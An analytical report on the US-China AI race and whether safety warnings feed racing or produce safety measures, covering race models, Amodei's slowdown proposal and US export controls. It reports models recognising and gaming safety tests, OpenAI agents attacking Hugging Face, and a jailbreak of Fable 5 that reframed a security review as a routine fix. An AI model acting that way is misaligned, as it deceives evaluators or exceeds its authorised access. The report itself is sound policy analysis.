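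Even published safety tests may become less informative. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them almost as often as American models do. While working through one scenario, DeepSeek's V4 Pro noted that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. This makes loss of control harder to assess, and the problem is now much the same in both countries.

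### Is China racing for superintelligence?

In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China was not racing even for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They wrote that most of the country's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and that its leaders had not made it a national target. They saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Instead, they said, the government was encouraging businesses to adopt AI because it wanted growth that depended less on cheap exports.

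Chinese plans contain little evidence of a race to build AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of China's national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That shows some official interest, but "explore" doesn't suggest urgency. The usual Chinese term for AGI also translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a translator can make an ordinary industrial policy sound like a plan to build a machine that outthinks people.

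The American case often depends on a different claim. The annual threat assessments say China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030, which matches the goal China's State Council announced in 2017. But a country could lead in factory robots and medical software without trying to build superintelligence. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes the 2030 goal largely in economic terms, as a $100 billion AI industry that adds more than $1 trillion of value to other industries. RAND expected China to remain "at least a close second" and also found that Chinese leaders wanted AI for military purposes. An analyst could reasonably worry about that without believing in a race for superintelligence.

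*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States race to acquire AGI through a "Manhattan Project-like program". That recommendation is not evidence that China is racing. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

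The sceptics have fewer independent sources than it first appears. The Transformer article draws heavily on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh on the same subject, and Rendall and colleagues cite his work for their own conclusion. RAND's report is a more independent check, and it qualifies one of their arguments. The Transformer article finds no concerted effort by the Chinese government to centralise computing power, which a state AGI project would need. But RAND describes a National Integrated Computing Network meant to pool computing resources from public and private data centres. A network like that could serve hospitals and small businesses, as the official plans suggest, but a government could later redirect some of it.

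Public documents also can't rule out a secret programme, but one would need many advanced chips, a lot of electricity and hundreds of specialists, all of which intelligence agencies can look for. Rendall and colleagues point out that China has not imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls seen in the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies have given away many of their best models, which would be odd if China saw them as a decisive weapon.

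Some Chinese companies are more ambitious about AGI than the state. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, though Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, also said in November 2025 that AI would not surpass humans for "a very long time". The phrase "China is racing" doesn't distinguish these companies from the state, so anyone writing a note to officials should specify whether they mean the Party leadership, the armed forces or particular companies.

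On the public evidence, the Chinese government was probably not racing for superintelligence by autumn 2026, but this judgement could soon be out of date. A sudden end to open model releases would be one warning sign. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai, and Alibaba said its next model would be open after keeping the previous one closed. ASPI warned that Xi's phrase is an old slogan that covers more than publishing models, so it is not a firm promise.

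### What Chinese policy says about safety

China's official documents discuss loss of control more openly than the American threat assessments do. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in September 2024, lists the risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. That year the Party leadership also called for an "AI security oversight system". The governance plan Premier Li Qiang announced in 2025 asks for AI to be safe, reliable, controllable and fair.

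These documents are better evidence of which concerns Chinese officials consider respectable than of what companies do. According to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, the authorities began work on a safety benchmark in July 2026. The problems it was meant to address included data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which are more ordinary than a system seizing control.

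Some prominent Chinese scientists do want more. In January 2026 Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, told the People's Daily that current safety methods would probably fail with superintelligent AI and that countries should slow the race towards it. Colville notes that Zeng recommended Xi's governance initiative for doing so. An American diplomat can take his remarks as a sign that the subject is open for discussion in Beijing, while remembering that the Party's main newspaper chose to print them.

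### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed risks and governance, and China objected to American restrictions on its AI sector, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a Bulgarian report that relays Chinese state radio. Later that year, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, must decide whether to fire nuclear weapons.

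Xi and Trump agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as wanting "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The aim suits both governments, because neither gains if a criminal gang can shut down a hospital. At their Washington summit in September, the two leaders added a channel for reporting AI incidents and planned the next talks for November.

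Trump wanted to call the subject "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but kept calling it artificial intelligence, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The more important uncertainty is how the two countries' channel for AI incidents would work. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose.

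Bessent has since outlined some of the agenda. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that the talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities. In November, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Sharing testing practice could be awkward for the Americans, whose benchmarking is classified and whose framework for reviewing models is unpublished.

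Specialists expect modest results from the September agreement. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said it might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other.

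The Hugging Face attack shows why that order matters. OpenAI took about a week to notice what its agents were doing. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Chinese officials might have spent most of that week investigating an attack from American systems while US officials had nothing to report.

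## Do safety warnings become arguments for racing?

People who make the race argument claim that their own country must develop AI first because it is dangerous or decisive. Safety researchers can unintentionally help them, because a test that shows a model could cripple a rival's hospitals also shows that it might make a powerful weapon. But most of the American officials who argued for speed in 2026 did not rely on safety warnings, and President Trump called the direst warnings a hoax. The clearest cases in which fear of AI led people to build it faster come from the AI companies.

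### The steps of the argument

The race argument usually runs like this:

1. Advanced AI will be decisive, so whoever has it first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
2. A hostile country may get it.
3. If we slow down, that country will carry on, and we will lose our lead.
4. So we should go faster.

The conclusion that a country should race also depends on two assumptions that people seldom state. One is that the country that builds the system first will be able to control it. The other is that going faster widens the lead, which is false if the rival can steal or copy each new model.

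Warnings about misuse support the claim that AI is decisive. Warnings about loss of control do too, because only a very capable system could escape its developers, but they also undermine the assumption that the winner of the race will control the AI. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and every other source of national strength. Warnings about poor security at AI companies undermine the argument for racing in a different way, because if a company is easy to steal from, working faster gives the thief a better model.

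A capability evaluation cannot show that a rival will refuse to slow down, because that depends on the rival's intentions. Public evidence about China's intentions is mixed.

An official can accept one part of a warning and disregard the rest. If a researcher writes that a model can break into most networks and sometimes ignores instructions to stop, an official who worries mainly about China will remember that it can break into networks.

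Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks people too easily accept the claim that AI is decisive. They rarely say which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, or how a slightly better model would produce military domination.

### *Situational Awareness* and its critics

The most influential version of the race argument came from someone who took loss of control seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI before publishing *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay, in June 2024. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher, and that it would then improve itself so quickly that superintelligence might follow within a year or so. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He also thought that Chinese spies could easily steal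 the secrets needed to build it from American laboratories, and that the US government would end up running its development as a secret national project.

Aschenbrenner believed that researchers could probably learn to control such systems but would need time at the most dangerous moment. With a lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, the United States could stop for an extra six months to work on safety. He therefore wanted the country to move fast now to build that lead.

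This argument is much better than the simple race argument because it gives a reason to think that racing could reduce the danger. But it only works if the leader actually stops. A government that has spent years insisting that every month counts may find stopping very hard, especially if its intelligence agencies report that the rival is catching up.

Soon afterwards, a critic writing on two AI safety forums argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he claimed to be describing. The critic drew on Nathan Sears's thesis that attempts to protect humanity fail when governments put the nation first. The critic also said that Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause with little argument, and that he was pessimistic about international cooperation but oddly confident that a race would not end in nuclear war.

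Some readers were only partly convinced by the critique. One agreed that Aschenbrenner had neglected the alternatives and so could not call his conclusion inevitable, but pointed out that this did not make the opposite conclusion right. He still thought Aschenbrenner's plan was probably better. Another objected to the critic's claim that a national framing was "definitionally" dangerous, since nobody can prove a fact about the world with a definition. The critic conceded that the wording was poor.

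The most important exchange was about what safety researchers should do if cooperation fails. One reader thought national security officials might be the only people who could persuade Republicans, because he saw so much political opposition to safety measures. The critic replied that pessimism about cooperation was no reason to support a plan with a bad record. The reader had admitted that he expected outreach to these officials to lead "more or less inevitably" to a government AI project. If he is right, a researcher can't ask them for safety measures without also encouraging a race. Events in 2026 don't support such a definite prediction, since the administration has neither started a national project nor slowed the companies down.

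### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, by which it meant a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project's suppliers the highest priority rating for defence orders. Researchers who study loss of control worry about this kind of system, but the recommendation did not make funding conditional on knowing how to control it.

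The idea had some support in the government. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project" in March 2025. In its report that November, the Commission proposed a "Quantum First" national goal for 2030, so it treats quantum technology as a race too.

The original Manhattan Project is a worrying precedent. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the project continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. A race for superintelligence that starts because people believe China is racing could likewise continue after that belief turns out to be wrong.

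### How a race makes teams less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a simple mathematical model to show why competitors might take risks that none of them wants. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, and the fastest team wins.

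Suppose there are two teams, each with a skill level and a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its safety level. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does no catastrophic harm, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 1 thinks defeat is as bad as disaster, and one with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins.

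Suppose the leader has a skill of 0.8, the follower has a skill of 0.5, and both have an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its speed is 0. The follower can then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.5, which gives it almost a 50 per cent chance of a safe victory, worth almost 0.5. The follower takes this risk because letting the leader win is worth only 0.4 to it (an 80 per cent chance of an outcome worth 0.5).

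If the leader cuts its safety level to 0.6, the follower has to go below 0.3 to win. Winning that way is worth less than 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth exactly 0.3, so the follower has no reason to go that low. The safest level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to undercut it is therefore 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. In general, this level is the gap in skill divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the chance of disaster would be 80 per cent. With the original gap but an enmity of 1, it would be 70 per cent.

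Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about skill can make the race more dangerous. If every level of skill between 0 and 1 is equally likely for each team, and the leader always chooses the safest level it can hold, the average chance of disaster is as follows:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's skill | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own skill | 56% | 67% |
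| Both teams' skill | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing have less reason to gamble, because they can't tell whether they are behind. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by being reckless. If teams also learn about their rivals, that can help a little, because a leader that sees a wide gap can be careful and still win. But a leader that sees a narrow gap will take more risk, even if the report of that gap is wrong. Estimates of the American lead over China vary widely, so an intelligence agency that chose the wrong one could do real damage.

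The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that there is only one prize, that the teams can't make an agreement, and that every gain in safety means an equal loss of speed. In practice, some safety work also makes a product better, since few companies want an agent that ignores its instructions. The percentages depend entirely on these assumptions and are not estimates of the real danger.

### The Manhattan trap

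In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the racers' main assumption, that superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, but argue against racing. They say the prospect of such an advantage would give rivals a strong reason to attack before the system was finished. A rushed project would also be more likely to lose control of the system. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would hold more power than a democracy could safely allow anyone.

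Some describe the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Whether a government chooses to race can depend on how likely it thinks disaster is. Suppose it values winning safely at 10, an agreement that both sides keep at 6, and either defeat or disaster at 0. If it thinks racing carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, secretly cheating on the agreement is worth 8, so it will cheat. If it thinks the risk is 50 per cent, cheating is worth only 5, so it will prefer to keep the agreement. In this example, a credible warning about loss of control can make both sides willing to leave a race that neither would have left before, provided they trust each other.

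The main objection is that both governments have to believe the warning, and each has to be able to check that the other is keeping its word. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but it did not ban underground tests, which were not detectable that way. From the outside, a data centre training a more powerful model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Katzke and Futerman are more convincing about the dangers of a race than about how the two governments could trust each other enough to stop.

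### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to prevent a race that would not require much trust between countries. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a country that tried to build superintelligence alone would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might start with spying and cyber attacks on the model's training, and eventually bomb the data centres. Each country would therefore hold back. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

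"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project-style program to build AGI because, in a line quoted by Semafor, it "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". A rival has reason to sabotage such a program both because the United States might succeed and gain control over the rival, and because it might lose control of the AI and kill everyone. A warning about loss of control therefore strengthens the case for deterring these programs with the threat of sabotage, even between governments that don't expect to fight each other.

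Researchers at RAND replied that the proposal rests on optimistic assumptions. Developers can spread their work across many data centres, so there may be no single place to attack. Countries struggled to track their rivals' progress on nuclear weapons, and software is much easier to hide than a uranium plant. Deterrence fails if the rival notices the project too late, and an unnecessary attack on an ordinary data centre could start a war.

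Deterrence also leaves a lot of room for racing. If nobody knows exactly what would provoke an attack, each country may keep racing until it finds out.

### Would regulation lose the race?

Politicians also use this argument about building superintelligence to oppose much smaller measures. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, after supporters warned that the United States might otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law.

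Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if three things are true: a lead gained through speed lasts, regulation slows companies down significantly, and the speed is worth more to national security than the oversight the country gives up. He thinks all three are false. He argues that AI capabilities spread within months, that clear rules reduce uncertainty for businesses, and that deregulation makes it easier to get help with biological weapons and harder to control advanced systems.

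His evidence on how long a lead lasts is weaker than he suggests. He relies on the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models in rankings based on people's votes on chatbot answers, but CAISI's tests later put a leading Chinese model about eight months behind. A supporter of racing could also reply that if AI starts to improve itself, a lead of a few months at the right moment might be enough to stay ahead permanently.

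His claim about regulation is more persuasive for some rules than for others. He notes that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. Requiring companies to report serious incidents would take them very little time. A licence that took six months to get would use up most of an eight-month lead, so an official who wants to require one has to show that it would prevent something worse than losing that lead.

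### Amodei's plan to slow down and stay ahead

In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company asked for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

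Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but not to stop training models. He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

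He thought that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how later ones might go wrong. By 2026 he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated plan could secure that time without the United States losing its lead.

Amodei accepted most of the race argument but not its conclusion. Anthropic had argued in its scenarios for 2028 that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI. Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark told NPR that the United States should stay ahead of China, partly by restricting exports of powerful chips. According to WYSO's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), Clark saw no contradiction between competition and cooperation, because the United States and the Soviet Union had negotiated about nuclear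 weapons.

Chinese state media did see a contradiction. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, calling the essay an attempt "to curb China's AI development" and preserve American control of the most advanced AI. A Chinese official who reads that both countries should slow down, and that China should also get fewer chips, may reasonably conclude that the proposal would put only China at a disadvantage.

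The New Indian Express piece makes the same criticism using a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against dangerous AI. The model describes a race between two countries, whose outcome depends on the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei hoped to prevent this by restricting China's access to chips. In the model, however, the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, giving Beijing evidence about incidents could do more than another export control. But the model is simplified, and a country without enough chips can't sprint.

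The obvious challenge to Amodei was that he could slow down on his own. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the heads of AI companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clark replied that Anthropic had slowed down several times, though he didn't say when or for how long, and argued that one company's restraint could not relieve the pressure on the others.

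Amodei gave a more concrete answer on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He also proposed laws that would let the government block unsafe models and might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

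In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Greg Casar, the Democratic congressman who had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, wanted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban would remove the danger of losing control only if every country obeyed it, so Amodei's argument about China is more than an excuse. But it also suits his company, which sells some of the most advanced models in the world and would benefit from restrictions on its Chinese competitors.

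### What the administration said

Trump rejected the slowdown two days after Amodei's first essay. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes the refusal mainly to Trump's view of AI as a contest with China. Trump also said that "whoever wins AI wins". So he accepted that AI was decisive but denied that it was dangerous in the way Amodei feared.

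Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took the risks more seriously. He was sworn in on 3 August, after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. In September he told CNBC that super intelligence, the administration's term for AI, was a "national security issue". He said no American should think a pause was a good strategy, because other countries were still developing the technology.

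Clayton spoke to the Wall Street Journal in October, when Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. According to an Arabic-language report of the interview, he said that coming second would increase both known and unknown risks, especially from adversaries, and that coming first would put the United States in a better position to deal with them.

The argument for racing is reasonable when the concern is misuse, because a country with the best model can use it to find and repair flaws in its own software before an attacker has a model as good. It is a poor argument when the concern is loss of control, because the first country to build a new kind of system is also the first to find out whether that system can be controlled, and cannot learn from other countries' mistakes.

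Clayton made his strongest statement about racing after a case of alleged spying. On 13 October, prosecutors and OpenAI officials announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi software engineer at the company, on allegations that he had hidden a recording device in one of its offices. Frudd reported in The Epoch Times that Clayton said the case underlined why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". Three days later, Clayton told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all had significant technical capability and that "we need to stay ahead of them".

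Clayton's conclusion doesn't follow from the incident, which weakens the race argument's assumption that secrets stay in the country. If somebody can record a company's confidential meetings, the company needs better security, and faster research would only give the spy more information to steal. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* also points out that Clayton did not say a government was behind the device.

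He called for responsibility as well as speed, saying in the same interview that the United States had to "lead and lead responsibly" and describing the Force's planned work on risks. But he mainly presented AI as amplifying existing cyber threats. In that account there is always an adversary to stay ahead of, but there was no adversary behind the attack on Hugging Face.

The Justice Department also treats preventing the misuse of AI as a way to protect American leadership in it. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a memorandum of 13 October that set up a task force for this purpose, focused especially on misuse by foreign states and criminal organisations. Its members will coordinate investigations and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force may well make misuse harder, but it is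 less suited to cases where an American company's own AI agents break into another firm, unless prosecutors can show that somebody broke the law.

The administration has not consistently chosen speed, however. In June it had used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, which suggests that winning is not its only concern. Officials seem willing to restrict who can use a model but not how fast companies develop the next one.

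### Did the warnings cause the racing?

An official who cites a danger as a reason to race may have already wanted to race. Showing that a warning changed the official's mind requires evidence of what they thought before hearing it, which the public record seldom contains.

Some warnings came too late to have caused the arguments for racing. On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can’t pause. You can’t, because the Chinese won’t pause", according to the Center for American Progress. Senator Mike Rounds had made the same argument in March 2023, on the day Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause. He said a pause would make no sense unless China proved that it would do the same, and Fox News' *Musk’s push to halt AI development makes no sense* reports that he feared a disadvantage of six months to a year. Rounds was explaining why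 he wouldn't act on the warning, not using it as a reason to go faster.

Two other politicians in that story later changed their emphasis, in opposite directions. JD Vance, then a senator, deferred to the experts who were raising the alarm, but as Vice President in 2025 he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, argued in 2023 that a halt would only help adversaries. In July 2026 he introduced a bill that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk". The two positions can be consistent, since a power to stop one dangerous project is not a general pause. His case shows that a person can make the China argument and still support strong safety measures.

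The best argument that warnings did influence the government concerns an earlier period. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that in 2021 and 2022, general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became concern about China in particular. On this account, policymakers came to think that the United States should slow China down and help American companies reach AGI, and the chip controls of October 2022 followed. The sequence is plausible, but the United States had other reasons to keep advanced chips from the Chinese armed forces. Showing how much the warnings contributed would require records of the officials' discussions.

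The evidence about companies is much better, because their founders have explained their reasons. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI later that year, and by 2017 Altman was citing China to make a similar case to intelligence officials. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016 and later co-founded Anthropic, believing that a careful company could make the whole industry safer. He now acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record justifies that acceleration, but nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved without the company.

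## Has security framing produced safety measures?

Security officials who take a warning about AI seriously can urge developers to move faster, but they can also have models tested, protect them from theft, limit who gets them, or slow the development of new ones. Governments can easily claim to have taken any of these safety measures, so this section sets a standard for judging such claims before reviewing the record.

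| Measure | What would count as success |
|---|---|
| Testing | People independent of the developer test a model before release, and the developer changes something because of what they find |
| Security of model weights | A foreign intelligence service would find a leading model much harder to steal than before |
| Limits on release | Likely attackers go without a dangerous capability while the people who defend networks keep it |
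| Slower development | Developers take longer over each new model, including those they use only internally |

By this standard, the American record from 2024 to 2026 is fair on testing, mixed on limits to release, and poor on theft and pace. Theft is the danger that security agencies understand best. Yet according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian in October 2026 that AI companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Irving's job at AISI was to test models, not to audit companies' defences, so his remark is more an informed opinion than a measurement. On pace, the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November was the company's own decision.

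### The 2024 memorandum

President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024. His executive order of the previous year had called for the memorandum, so no incident prompted it. In it, he directed agencies to adopt AI faster and the AI Safety Institute to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover help with cyber attacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Although the memorandum was written for security agencies, the tests were also to cover whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour on its own, which is close to loss of control.

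The institute did test two models, but the memorandum had little to do with it, because the institute had already signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. It published its results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December, both jointly with its British counterpart. The American Civil Liberties Union objected to the rules that accompanied the memorandum because they left the security agencies to police their own use of AI.

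When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he also told officials to review everything done under it, including the memorandum. He signed a new national security memorandum in June 2026, so anyone citing the 2024 text as current policy would need to check it against the newer one. Government testing continued through both changes, which suggests it depended more on the developers' cooperation than on either document.

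### Anthropic as a "supply chain risk"

In early 2026 the Pentagon used a security power against Anthropic, which wanted to limit how the armed forces used its models. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they couldn't agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label no American business had received before. The label barred the armed forces from using the models, and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

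Anthropic's reason was partly about safety. According to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, it argued that AI was not reliable enough for the battlefield without strict guardrails. An official could fairly reply that a government, not its supplier, should decide how its forces fight. That is a reason to buy from another company, as the Pentagon did when it signed a deal with OpenAI for similar classified work, but it doesn't explain the "supply chain risk" label. American procurement law describes such a risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and this dispute was about contract terms.

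Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Whatever the ruling, other developers will have noticed that a company can be treated as a security threat for insisting on a safeguard.

### The June 2026 export directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block requests for help with hacking. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to provide either one to any foreign national without a licence. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

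Herrera and Nolan trace the order to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent the same day, and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every laboratory's frontier models. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

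Anthropic and the White House disagree about what happened in between. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, claims that Dario Amodei called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused (*They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, while officials say the company failed to honour the executive order Trump had signed ten days earlier.

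### What evidence did the government have?

Officials gave more than one reason for the order, and each needs different evidence. Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Sacks stressed the jailbreak. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos.

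Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. That is compatible with what Reuters saw, because a letter can name a danger without giving reasons to think it likely.

The evidence on the jailbreak is the easiest to assess, and it is weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, the capability the government was keeping from Chinese military intelligence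 was already available in a Chinese model.

Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and seems to be the only outside expert to have read Amazon's report, reached a similar view. According to her account, quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #3* by the blogger thezvi, the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review it for security problems but agreed when they presented the work as an ordinary repair. People then had to carry out several steps by hand. She thought this should never have led to an export control.

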